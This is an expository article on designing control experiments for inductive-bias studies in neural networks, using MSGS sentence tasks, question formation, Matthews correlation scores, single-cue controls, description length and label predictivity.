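# Control experiments and confounds in studies of inductive bias with ambiguous cues

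## The experiment, and the rival explanations of its result

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to settle on one rule rather than another when its training examples fit both. Researchers measure such biases in neural networks, which are programs that adjust many internal weights until their outputs match a set of labelled examples. They train a network on examples in which two properties of the input always indicate the same label, then test it on items where they indicate different labels. If the answers on those items mostly follow one property, the researchers conclude that the network is biased toward it.

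A cue is a property that a learner could use to predict the label, such as a word, a colour or a grammatical position. A learner's answers can favour one cue for reasons other than a preference for it. These other causes are called confounds, and an experimenter who has not excluded them cannot tell whether the answers reflect a preference. A control experiment is an extra run that removes one confound or measures it on its own.

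### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a learner sees a blue triangle and hears that it is a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object". McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) use this example in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* to introduce the idea of a bias. A learner that leans towards shape will choose "triangle", and one that leans towards colour will choose "blue object". More examples help only if some of them separate shape from colour.

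The same holds for any finite set of examples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Which Features Matter* that infinitely many functions agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere. What a network does with new inputs therefore depends on the network as well as on its data. Its bias may come partly from how its designers built it and partly from earlier training, since a network already trained on a large body of text starts a new task with different weights than a fresh one.

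With two yes/no cues, A and B, one can count the rules. Every input falls into one of four cells. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) sets out this partition formally.

| Cell | Cue A | Cue B | Where the experimenter uses it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | training | 1 |
| Neither | no | no | training | 0 |
| A only | yes | no | test | 1 by cue A, 0 by cue B |
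| B only | no | yes | test | 0 by cue A, 1 by cue B |

The cues always agree in the top two cells, which make up the ambiguous training set, and always disagree in the bottom two, which make up the conflict set.

A rule that depends only on these two cues gives an answer, 0 or 1, in each of four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. The training set fixes the answer in two cells, which eliminates twelve rules. The other four fit every training example: follow A, follow B, answer 1 if either cue is present, and answer 1 only if both are. They differ only in the conflict cells.

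Lovering and colleagues call one cue the target, meaning that it gives the true label by definition, and call the other spurious. Nothing in the ambiguous training set justifies calling one cue, rather than the other, correct.

### Sentences with "-ing" and "the"

Warstadt and colleagues built a set of computer-generated English sentences called MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, to test versions of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. They took versions already trained on ordinary text and trained them further to sort sentences into two classes. They paired each of four linguistic cues, which require some grasp of grammar, with each of five surface cues, which a program could detect from the string of words, to make 20 ambiguous tasks. Nine more tasks, one for each cue, serve as controls.

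One of the 20 pairs will serve as a running example. The linguistic cue is that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface cue is that the sentence contains the word "the".

| Use | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | yes | yes | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Training, label 0 | no | no | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
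| Conflict | yes | no | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Conflict | no | yes | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |

The sentences are clumsy because each must have exactly one verb in "-ing", either in the main clause or in a subordinate one. Detecting the ending somewhere in the sentence is therefore not enough, and the network has to identify which verb is the main one. For the other cue, it only has to find "the".

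The program generates sentences in groups of eight by crossing the two cues with two families of sentence frames, one for training and one for testing. The table shows half of one such group. The other half consists of conflict sentences in the training frames, which the researchers can add to the training set in small amounts, and ambiguous sentences in the test frames, which show whether the network can process unfamiliar frames at all.

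### Turning statements into questions

The other, older running example is English question formation. A speaker turns "the newts do see my yak" into a question by moving the auxiliary "do" to the front. Two rules fit this equally well: move the main verb's auxiliary, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear a sentence that distinguishes the two rules, yet all learn the main-verb rule. He concluded that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on grammatical structure. Other linguists dispute the claim about what children hear. An experimenter training a network controls its input and can guarantee that it contains no sentences that distinguish the rules.

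McCoy and colleagues did this with a vocabulary of 75 words. The network receives a statement followed by an instruction word, and must either copy the statement or turn it into a question. Statements with a relative clause attached to the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", appear in training only with the instruction to copy, so training never includes their question forms. At test time, the network must turn these statements into questions. The main-verb rule yields "do the newts who don't fly see my yak?", and the first-auxiliary rule yields the ungrammatical "don't the newts who fly do see my yak?"

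The answer here is a word rather than a 0 or a 1, but each auxiliary still fits one of the four cells, according to whether it belongs to the main verb and whether it comes first. In the training item "the newts do see my yak who does fly", "do" belongs to the main verb and comes first, while "does" meets neither condition. In the test item, "don't" comes first but "do" belongs to the main verb.

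McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each output question because, in pilot runs, most networks cut the rest short or swapped similar words. They therefore left out items whose two auxiliaries were identical. For most architectures, the first word was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a network that rarely produced the main verb's auxiliary was nearly always producing the sentence's first auxiliary.

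Their results show how much the learner contributes. They compared two standard recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, which read a sentence one word at a time. With the same training data and the same mechanism for looking back at the input, the GRU put the main verb's auxiliary first in 78% of the test items, while the LSTM did so in 5% (medians over 100 training runs each).

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used this design more recently in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. They trained small language models on one language and then on English, after removing the English sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. This tested whether evidence for the subject rule in the first language would carry over to English. When the first language was German, adding that evidence raised accuracy on one English agreement test from 52.8% to 54.5%,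 where guessing gives 50%.

### The conflict score

Warstadt and colleagues use the Matthews correlation to measure how closely the network's answers on the conflict set follow one cue rather than the other. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros. They compare the network's answers with the labels implied by the linguistic cue, so a score of 1 means that every answer follows the linguistic cue, and −1 means that every answer follows the surface cue.

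To compute it, sort the conflict items into four counts. Let *a* be the number of items where the main verb calls for 1 and the network answers 1, and *b* the number where the main verb calls for 1 and the network answers 0. Let *c* be the number where the main verb calls for 0 and the network answers 1, and *d* the number where it calls for 0 and the network answers 0. The formula, which Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, give in the equivalent terms of true and false positives and negatives, is

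$$\text{score} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

In a conflict set, the word "the" indicates 0 whenever the main verb indicates 1, and vice versa. So *a* and *d* count the answers that follow the main verb, and *b* and *c* count those that follow "the". Here are three invented networks, each with 100 conflict items, 50 of each kind.

| Invented network | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Score |
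|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the main verb | 46 | 4 | 6 | 44 | 0.80 |
| Follows "the" | 3 | 47 | 45 | 5 | −0.84 |
| Follows neither | 26 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 0.02 |

For the top row, the numerator *ad* − *bc* is 46 × 44 − 4 × 6 = 2,000. The product under the root is 50 × 50 × 52 × 48 = 6,240,000, and its root is about 2,498. Dividing gives 2,000 / 2,498 = 0.80. In the middle row, the numerator is 3 × 5 − 47 × 45 = −2,100 and the root is the same, which gives −0.84. The bottom row has a numerator of only 50.

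Several behaviours can produce a score near zero. The network may be guessing, or it may follow the main verb in half of the sentences and "the" in the other half. It may also have learned to answer 1 only when both cues are present, in which case it answers 0 to every conflict item. Then *a* and *c* are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to score the constant answer as zero. *Plus ça change*, a paper on predicting where proteins go in a cell, follows this convention too. An experimenter should report the four counts, because they at least distinguish a constant answer from the other two cases.

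The score also depends on the mix of items. Judged by the main-verb cue, the network in the top row is right on 92% of the items labeled 1 and 88% of those labeled 0. If 90% of the items in the conflict set were labeled 1 and these accuracies stayed the same, its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.65. When labels and answers both split about evenly, the score is roughly twice the accuracy minus one. On this scale, the LSTM's 5% accuracy on question formation corresponds to about −0.90 and the GRU's 78% to 0.56.

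Mixing up accuracies and Matthews correlations can reverse a conclusion. In *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture*, Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed (2025) retrained a small language model called ELC-BERT and reported average MSGS scores between 39 and 47, against 29.4 for the original. They describe their scores as average accuracies, but the original figure comes from an evaluation by Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, that used Matthews correlations written as percentages. A score of 44% would show a clear lean towards the linguistic cues if it were a correlation, but a slight lean away from them if it were an accuracy on conflict items.

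### What could produce a score of −0.84

For these experiments, a preference is a tendency to follow one cue when the learner can learn both and the training data support both equally. McCoy and colleagues use the word more loosely, saying that a model prefers one rule if its behaviour is more consistent with that rule than with the other. The middle network's score is enough to show that it prefers "the" in this looser sense. The score alone cannot establish a preference in the strict sense, which is a claim about the learner.

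A network that can learn both cues may still learn one more easily than the other. Lovering and colleagues found that two quantities together predict which cue a network will use: how easily the network can extract each cue, and how much evidence the training data contain against relying on the spurious one. They treat ease of extraction as a measure of the bias itself, which seems right. A cue that is harder to extract can lose out to an easier one, and a preference may be no more than this, provided that the network can learn both cues.

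Six things other than a preference for "the" could have produced the score of −0.84, alone or in combination. With the cues exchanged, the same six could explain a score of +0.84.

- The network may be unable to learn the main-verb cue. Warstadt and colleagues discarded results whenever the same model had failed a single-cue control, a run in which only one of the two cues predicts the label.
- The training data may favour "the", if only slightly. In an artificial task with number sequences, Lovering and colleagues found that counterexamples making up 0.1% of the training set were enough for a network to abandon one cue altogether, provided the other was about as easy to detect.
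- Words may leak from training to test: a network that has memorised "the vase" as a mark of label 1 will seem to follow "the" wherever that phrase recurs. Shared vocabulary mattered a great deal to Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose transfer effect failed once the two training stages had no vocabulary entries in common, even when both stages used the same English text.
- A third cue, one the experimenter did not intend, may go along with "the". It is the commonest word in English, so a network that responds to very common words in general would give much the same answers.
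- The conflict items may spoil the main-verb cue, for instance by placing the main verb after a kind of clause that never occurred in training. A network that had learned both cues would then have only "the" left to go on.
- The run may be a fluke of its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. When McCoy and colleagues retrained one architecture with nothing changed but the seed, the share of main-verb answers ranged from 17% to 90%.

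## Showing that each cue can be learned alone

A network might follow "the" only because it cannot learn the main-verb cue. To rule this out, the experimenter runs a single-cue control for each cue and interprets the conflict score only if both controls succeed.

1. Start from the same weights as in the ambiguous run, and keep the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training the same.
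2. Build a training set in which one cue determines the label and the other says nothing about it.
3. Train, then test on sentences with new frames. If the cue depends on particular words, use new words as well.
4. Repeat with the roles of the cues exchanged.
5. Fix the pass mark before looking at any conflict score.

The first step matters because a network may learn a cue in a long run but miss it in a short one. McCoy and colleagues ran into this problem when they added brackets to their sentences to mark the grammatical structure. The longer inputs made the task harder, so the researchers had to double the patience setting, which sets how long training continues without improvement. An experimenter who lengthens training to fix a failed control has to lengthen the ambiguous run too.

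The third step guards against memorisation. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a classifier can reach a perfect score even on randomly labelled tasks if the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences. They therefore tested every control on unfamiliar frames. For cues such as irregular past-tense verbs, they also used different verbs in training and test.

### What to do with the other cue

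In a control for the main verb, the experimenter has to decide how often "the" appears. It can appear in no sentences, in every sentence, or in half of them regardless of the label. The counts below are for a training set of 10,000 sentences.

| Treatment of "the" | "-ing", with "the" | "-ing", without | No "-ing", with "the" | No "-ing", without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
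| Always present | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Varied independently | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Holding "the" constant removes a distraction, so a failure is strong evidence that the network cannot learn the main-verb cue with this training. A success is weaker evidence that it can, because "the" varies in the ambiguous and conflict sets.

Varying the cues independently comes closer to the real test, because the cues now conflict in half of the training sentences. A network that passes has shown that it can answer by the main verb when "the" indicates the opposite answer. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build their single-cue data sets this way, shuffling every variable except the one under study. Putting equal numbers of sentences in each of the four cue combinations is safer than assigning them at random, which leaves small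 accidental correlations.

The choice of design sometimes depends on what material can be made. Lovering and colleagues could easily make number sequences that contained only the target cue. This was often difficult with English sentences, so they compared sentences containing both cues with sentences containing only the spurious one, which kept the spurious cue constantly present. When every combination of cues can be made, varying the other cue independently is the better default. If the network fails under that design, a second run with the other cue held constant will show whether the variation caused the failure.

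### The controls in MSGS

Each of the nine control tasks in MSGS has 30,000 sentences. The program generates the sentences in groups of four, crossing the cue with the two families of sentence frames. It does not cross the cue with any particular competing cue, so one control works for every pair that includes the cue. Separate controls for both cues in each of the 20 pairs would have required 40 tasks.

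Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa. They trained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public version, which they estimated had seen about 30 billion words. They ran each version on every control at three learning rates, for a total of 351 control runs, about a tenth of the study's 3,471 runs.

Each combination of a version and a learning rate had to reach a Matthews correlation of 0.7 to pass a control. A combination that failed one linguistic control lost its results on five of the 20 ambiguous tasks, and one that failed one surface control lost its results on four. Judging each learning rate separately is stricter than taking the best of the three, since a version that learns a cue at one rate may not learn it at another.

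One of the candidate tasks the researchers left out asked whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog." They excluded it because only the public version could solve it, even with no competing cue.

On the nine cues that remained, most versions scored near the ceiling, but versions trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two linguistic cues. One was whether the sentence contains an adjective. The other was the difference between "Sue is eager to sleep", where "eager" describes Sue, and "Sue is likely to sleep", where "likely" describes the event of her sleeping.

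The smaller versions passed most of the linguistic controls but still followed surface cues when the two kinds of cue conflicted. The conflict scores alone could not rule out that these versions had learned too little grammar to do otherwise. Every version except the public one clearly favoured surface cues, most strongly those trained on the least text, and even the public version often followed them. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that a network needs little text to learn linguistic features and far more to start relying on them.

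A pass mark of 0.7 is fairly lenient. With labels and answers evenly split, it corresponds to 85% accuracy. A network that just reaches it for one cue will look more biased towards the other cue than it is. Suppose a network has learned the main verb to 85% and "the" to 100%, and that over ten runs it follows each cue five times. The five main-verb runs score about 0.70 and the other five score −1.00. The average is −0.15, which wrongly suggests a bias towards "the". The control scores should therefore appear beside the conflict scores, so that readers can see how high the conflict score could have gone.

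Lovering and colleagues report that BERT and T5, two pretrained language models, exceeded 99% accuracy on every target cue when tested on it in isolation. A smaller network built on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, did so for only 11 of 20 pairs, which the researchers say partly explains why its results were less clear.

### How failed controls move an average

Here are two hypothetical networks, one trained on a little text and the other on a lot. The rival cue in all four tasks is the word "the", and both networks pass the control for it.

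| Linguistic cue | Small: control | Small: conflict | Large: control | Large: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb in "-ing" | 0.95 | −0.40 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Irregular past tense | 0.92 | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Adjective present | 0.68 | −0.94 | 0.96 | −0.50 |
| "Eager" against "likely" | 0.30 | −0.98 | 0.93 | −0.70 |

Averaged over all four tasks, the small network scores −0.63 and the large one −0.20, a gap of 0.43. With a pass mark of 0.7, the small network failed the controls for two tasks. Without those tasks, its average rises to −0.30, so about half of its apparent lean towards "the" came from tasks on which it had failed to learn the alternative cue alone.

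The gap has now shrunk to 0.10 because the large network's average still includes the two hardest tasks and the small network's no longer does. On the two tasks that both networks passed, the large one averages 0.20 and the gap is 0.50, so the 0.10 understates the difference that more text made. Dropping failed controls corrects each network's own score, but networks also need to be compared on the same tasks. This applies to the plot in which Warstadt and colleagues pool all surviving runs for each amount of text, because the versions trained on the least text had failed more controls. They also plot each pair of cues separately and show the failed runs in grey, so readers can compare versions on the same pair.

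The pass mark also affects the average. At 0.65, the small network's adjective task would have stayed in the analysis, and the network's average would have been −0.51 instead of −0.30. When one borderline control changes the result this much, the experimenter should report the average at several pass marks.

### Training on data that support one rule

In question formation, the experimenter cannot remove the rival cue, because every statement with an auxiliary has a first auxiliary. As a control, McCoy and colleagues instead added examples on which the two rules disagree and labelled them all according to one rule.

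They did so in particular because one of their networks might have been unable to express the first-auxiliary rule. This network processed each sentence along its grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied. After ambiguous training, it put the main verb's auxiliary first in 99% of conflict items, compared with 3% or less for an ordinary GRU that reads word by word and cannot look back at its input. If the tree-based network could not express the first-auxiliary rule, the 99% would not be evidence of a preference.

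So they trained both kinds of network on each rule separately. One training set turned "my yaks that do read don't giggle" into "don't my yaks that do read giggle?", and the other turned it into "do my yaks that read don't giggle?" They did the same for a second task, tense reinflection, in which the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", "swam" becomes "swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. They trained 100 networks of each kind on each of the four training sets.

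| Task and training data | What the figure measures | Word-by-word GRU | Tree-based GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, one rule supported | Correct first word, under either rule | 100% | 100% |
| Questions, ambiguous | Main-verb answers on conflict items | 1–3% | 99% |
| Tense, one rule supported | Correct main verb, under either rule | 91% | 99% |
| Tense, ambiguous | Subject-agreement answers on conflict items | 4% | 94% |

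Each network learned either rule equally well when the training data required it. Tree structure therefore did not prevent a network from learning the rival rule, and reading word by word did not prevent one from learning the grammatical rule. The GRU reached only 91% on tense, but it did so for both rules, so the shortfall cannot explain why it chose the nearest noun. Although this control does not isolate a cue, because the rival rule still fits all the training items on which the two rules agree, it does answer the objection about what the networks could express.

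McCoy and colleagues also required models to pass an ordinary test, which uses new items of the same kind as the training items. The cut-off was 50% of output sentences exactly right. One model that failed was a hybrid that read word by word but produced its output along a tree. It got 0% of ordinary test sentences right, yet it chose the main verb's auxiliary in 90% of conflict items, which on its own would look like a strong grammatical preference.

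The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because one counts whole sentences and the other counts only the first word. In most of its errors, the hybrid replaced a word with another of the same part of speech, such as "my" for "your". "Do" and "don't" are also the same part of speech, so a network with this weakness may begin with the right auxiliary for the wrong reason. Random confusion between two auxiliaries would give about 50%, so the 90% probably reflects something the hybrid learned. But we can't safely call it a preference between two rules, because the network could carry out neither on ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues left the hybrid out when they named the model that had both passed the test and favoured the main-verb rule. They called the conflict behaviour of another network that failed the test, a simple recurrent network, uninformative.

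Passing the ordinary test is necessary, but it is weaker evidence than passing a single-cue control. Every ordinary item contains both cues, so a network can score 100% after learning only one of them.

### Two cues at the ceiling, one far easier

Both controls can succeed even if the network needs a hundred examples to learn one cue and a hundred thousand to learn the other, and final accuracy does not show this difference. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained classifiers on the internal activity of ELMo, a language model released in 2018, to label words with their parts of speech. In a second task, the labels were arbitrary tags, and each word kept the same tag in every context. At ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). By their measure of effort, however,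 the arbitrary tags were much harder, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones.

That measure is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs. A sender has the sentences and their labels, and a receiver has only the sentences. They agree on a network, its seed and its training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit per yes/no label. Both then train identical networks on that block, and the sender uses the network's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels.

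A label to which the network gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A label predicted at 50% costs one bit, and one predicted at 99% costs about 0.01. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *S* is the number of blocks, *t*ᵢ is the number of examples sent by the end of block *i*, and *p* with subscript θᵢ is the prediction of the network trained on those examples. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of the data, and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%. In practice nobody transmits anything. The experimenter trains the network on larger and larger portions and adds up its losses on the portions that follow.

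Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels and only four blocks.

| Labels already received | Labels in the next block | Bits per label, easy cue | Bits per label, hard cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Total bits** | | **115** | **395** |

A network trained on all 1,000 examples might answer almost perfectly for either cue. The hard cue's description is still more than three times as long as the other cue's, because the network was slow to learn the hard cue.

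Lovering and colleagues measured description lengths this way on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, training the whole network each time. The description took 0.29 kilobits when the cue was whether the number 1 occurs, and 397.64 kilobits when it was whether the first number equals the last. For the spurious cue, whether the number 2 occurs, it took about 0.4 kilobits.

The large figure is about twice the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes/no labels without a network, so the network's predictions lengthened the message. This can happen when a network trained on a small block assigns high probabilities to wrong labels, since a correct label given a probability of only 1/16 takes four bits to send. The researchers attribute the excess to overfitting in the early blocks. The figure shows that the cue was very hard to learn, but dividing it by the other cue's figure doesn't show that it was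 1,371 times as hard. Only the final accuracy can show whether the network eventually mastered the cue.

How the other cue is handled also affects the result. The figure of 397.64 kilobits comes from a comparison in which the number 2 occurred in every sequence. When the number 2 never occurred, the same target cue took 607.46 kilobits. The four target cues tested had the same order of difficulty either way, so rankings are more trustworthy here than ratios.

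The description lengths of two cues are comparable only at the same sample size and with the same label noise. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that description length grows without limit as examples accumulate if the inputs do not fully determine the labels. For example, when a random 10% of yes/no labels are wrong, even a perfect predictor needs about 0.47 bits per label, or 4,700 bits for every 10,000 labels. The paper's remedy is to fix a target loss and count only the bits above it.

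The other precaution is to measure how easily each cue is learned on single-cue data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a spurious cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. If the two cues are correlated in the data, some of the apparent ease of learning one may come from the other.

### Whether to match difficulty

Once an experimenter knows that one cue was far easier, there are two opposite views of what to do about it.

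On one view, unequal ease of learning is a confound. Suppose a study finds that networks follow surface cues and concludes that they prefer surface cues to grammatical ones. If every surface cue was also quicker to learn, networks that adopted whichever cue they learned first would produce the same results. There is a hint of this in MSGS. Sentence length, one of its surface cues, was mostly passed over for the linguistic cues even in versions of RoBERTa that favoured the other surface cues, so being a surface cue was evidently not enough for a cue to be preferred. Length may have been harder to extract than the presence of "the", but the controls recorded final scores, which cannot show whether it was.

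*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks can favour a cue just because it is easier to pick up. The researchers generated inputs from two hidden values, each of which gave the correct label 90% of the time. When they scaled one value up to make it more available, networks relied on it more. In a version with images, one value set the colour of a circle and the other set the colour of a square. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the circle as it grew larger relative to the square, although both remained equally predictive. When the difference in size was large enough, it favoured the circle even if the circle was less reliable. An experimenter who always drew the circle larger could therefore mistake this effect of size for a preference for circles.

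The opposite view is that such experiments measure how easily a network learns each cue, which depends on the network as well as the data. Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks trained on their data showed relatively little bias, while adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. They measure bias as the difference between a network's reliance on a cue and that of a statistically optimal classifier, which weighs cues only by how well they predict the label. By that definition, any extra reliance due to ease of learning counts as bias. Adjusting the cues until each network learned them equally easily would remove the difference between networks that the experiment was meant to find.

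Lovering and colleagues take this view too. In their language tasks, models relied on the easiest target cues even when no training examples counted against the competing cue, though the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that ease was the cause.

Marty and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They propose that a network behaves as if it chose the cue that takes the fewest bits in total, counting a fixed number for learning the cue and a further number per label for the errors that remain. They estimate the fixed number from single-cue data, as the bits used before the network has finished learning. Suppose that colour takes 200 bits to learn and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. Colour takes fewer bits in total up to 4,500 examples, where both take 2,450, and shape takes fewer after that.

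The test used handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the task was to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of cues, which rarely holds outside a laboratory task.

In a fully ambiguous training set, both cues fit every label, so their formula gives the cues equal costs per label and only the fixed costs differ. A learner should then prefer the easier cue at every sample size, and that preference would reflect only the difference in ease. Their experiments do not directly test this case, because the switching points they predict exist only where one cue is more predictive than the other.

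Two cues that are equally easy to learn may not stay that way. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent properties of 32 yes/no inputs through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Training the hard property first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Networks can therefore learn two properties equally accurately while representing them very unequally, and these representations depend partly on what the network learned first. The experiment does not show which property a network would follow if the two conflicted, because they never competed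 for the same answer.

Experimenters can largely settle the dispute over ease of learning by stating what their claim is about. How easily a learner learns a cue is part of its bias if the claim is about that learner, but it is a confound if the claim is about a kind of cue.

| Claim | Single-cue controls | Ease of the cues |
|---|---|---|
| The network will answer by "the" on items like these | Not needed | Not needed |
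| It follows "the" although it could have learned the main verb | Both passed | Worth reporting, no need to match |
| One network leans more towards grammar than another | Both passed by both networks, on the same tasks | Measure for each network, do not match |
| Networks favour surface cues because they are surface cues | Both passed | Match, or vary separately from the kind of cue |
| Ease itself decides which cue wins | Both passed | Change the ease of a cue and keep the cue the same |

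For a claim about kinds of cue, exact matching is rarely practical, because two cues that are equally easy for one network to learn may not be for another. Including easy and hard cues of each kind, then checking whether the kind still makes a difference among cues of similar description length, is usually simpler. Warstadt and colleagues did not do this, but their main conclusion does not depend on it. They compared the same cues across networks trained on different amounts of text, and their controls were right for that comparison. It remains open whether RoBERTa came to favour the main verb because it is grammatical or because long training had made it easy to find.

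## Matching label noise and class balance

Two cues can pass their controls and still differ in predictivity, which is how often a cue gives the right label in the training data. If "the" gives the right label more often than the main verb does, even a learner with no preference should follow "the", and its conflict score will look like a bias. Unequal numbers of the two labels can cause a similar misreading. The experimenter therefore has to show that the cues are equally predictive and the labels equally common in the training data.

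### What an unbiased learner would answer

Suppose cue A gives the right label in 99% of training examples and cue B in 95%. Suppose also that the two labels are equally common and that the cues err independently, so that a mistake by A makes a mistake by B neither more nor less likely. On a conflict item, exactly one cue is right. The chance that A is right and B wrong is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, and the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. Given that the cues disagree, the probability that A is right is

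$$P(\text{A right} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B) + (1-p_A)p_B} = \frac{0.0495}{0.0590} \approx 0.84$$

where *p* with subscript A or B is the cue's predictivity.

The label follows A on about 84% of conflict items, but a learner that always gives its best guess will follow A on all of them, because A is more likely to be right each time. Its conflict score will be 1.00 in A's favour, which looks like the strongest possible preference even though it results from a difference of four percentage points in the data.

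In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) proves a similar result for a learner that learns the cues' weights from data. The learner is a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per cue, with a penalty on large weights. If the cues err independently and the data are unlimited, it follows the more predictive cue on every conflict item, however small the difference in predictiveness. If one cue is always right and the other is usually right, the regression still gives the weaker cue some weight, but never enough to change an answer.

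The table applies the formula to training sets of 10,000 examples.

| Predictivity of A | Predictivity of B | Examples where only A is right | Examples where only B is right | Conflict items on which the label follows A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 95% | 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 10 | 0 | 100% |

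The last column depends on how many times more often B is wrong than A, so the gap between the two percentages is a poor guide to it. A gap of 0.9 points near 100% favours A more strongly than a gap of four points at lower percentages.

With two perfect cues, the formula divides zero by zero because the cues never disagree in the training set, so any consistent answer on the conflict set must come from the learner. With two equally noisy cues, the training set does contain disagreements, and each cue is right in half of them. That design suits material in which no cue is perfect, but the experimenter should fix the counts exactly. If each cue independently has a 5% chance of being wrong on each of 10,000 examples, the cues will disagree on about 950, and one cue will typically be right on about 30 more of these than the other by chance.

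### Ten examples in ten thousand

Warstadt and colleagues measured how much evidence it takes to switch a network from a surface cue to a linguistic one. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of each ambiguous training set with conflict examples labelled according to the linguistic cue, a procedure known as inoculation. The linguistic cue still predicted every label, and the surface cue predicted at least 99% of them.

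In one task, the sentences labelled 1 contained an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept" and were also in title case. The public version of RoBERTa needed only 0.1% inoculation, or ten examples in 10,000, to classify sentences by the verb. The versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only at 1%, or 100 examples. The version trained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never came to rely on the verb.

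The pattern was similar across all 20 tasks. Without inoculation, the public version had already shifted partway from surface to linguistic cues. The 1-billion-word versions switched between 0.1% and 0.3% inoculation, and the 10-million-word and 100-million-word versions switched between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word versions never switched completely. Inoculation can therefore rank networks that all score near −1 on the ordinary conflict set, because a network that switches with less inoculation has a weaker preference for surface cues.

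The network went through the 10,000 sentences five times in batches of 16, so at most 50 of its 3,125 updates involved any of the ten conflict examples. Their influence probably comes from the loss that training reduces, which grows steeply when the network gives the right label a low probability. Suppose the network has learned to follow title case with 99.9% confidence. Each of the 9,990 ordinary examples then adds about 0.0014 bits to the loss, or 14 bits in all. Each of the ten conflict examples adds about 10 bits, or 100 in all, so a thousandth of the data accounts for about seven-eighths of the remaining loss.

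The uniformity of computer-generated sentences may also help. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* derives the weights that a linear network, trained on squared error, gives to clusters of similar examples. For two clusters in unrelated directions, each centred at distance 1 from the origin, with 95% of the data in one, the formula gives the larger cluster a weight of 0.49 and the smaller 0.05 if the variance within clusters is 1. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. A rare cluster therefore gets almost as much weight as a common one when the examples within each cluster are nearly identical. RoBERTa is far from linear, so this is only suggestive for MSGS, but it is a reason not to assume that ten examples would have the same effect in varied, natural text.

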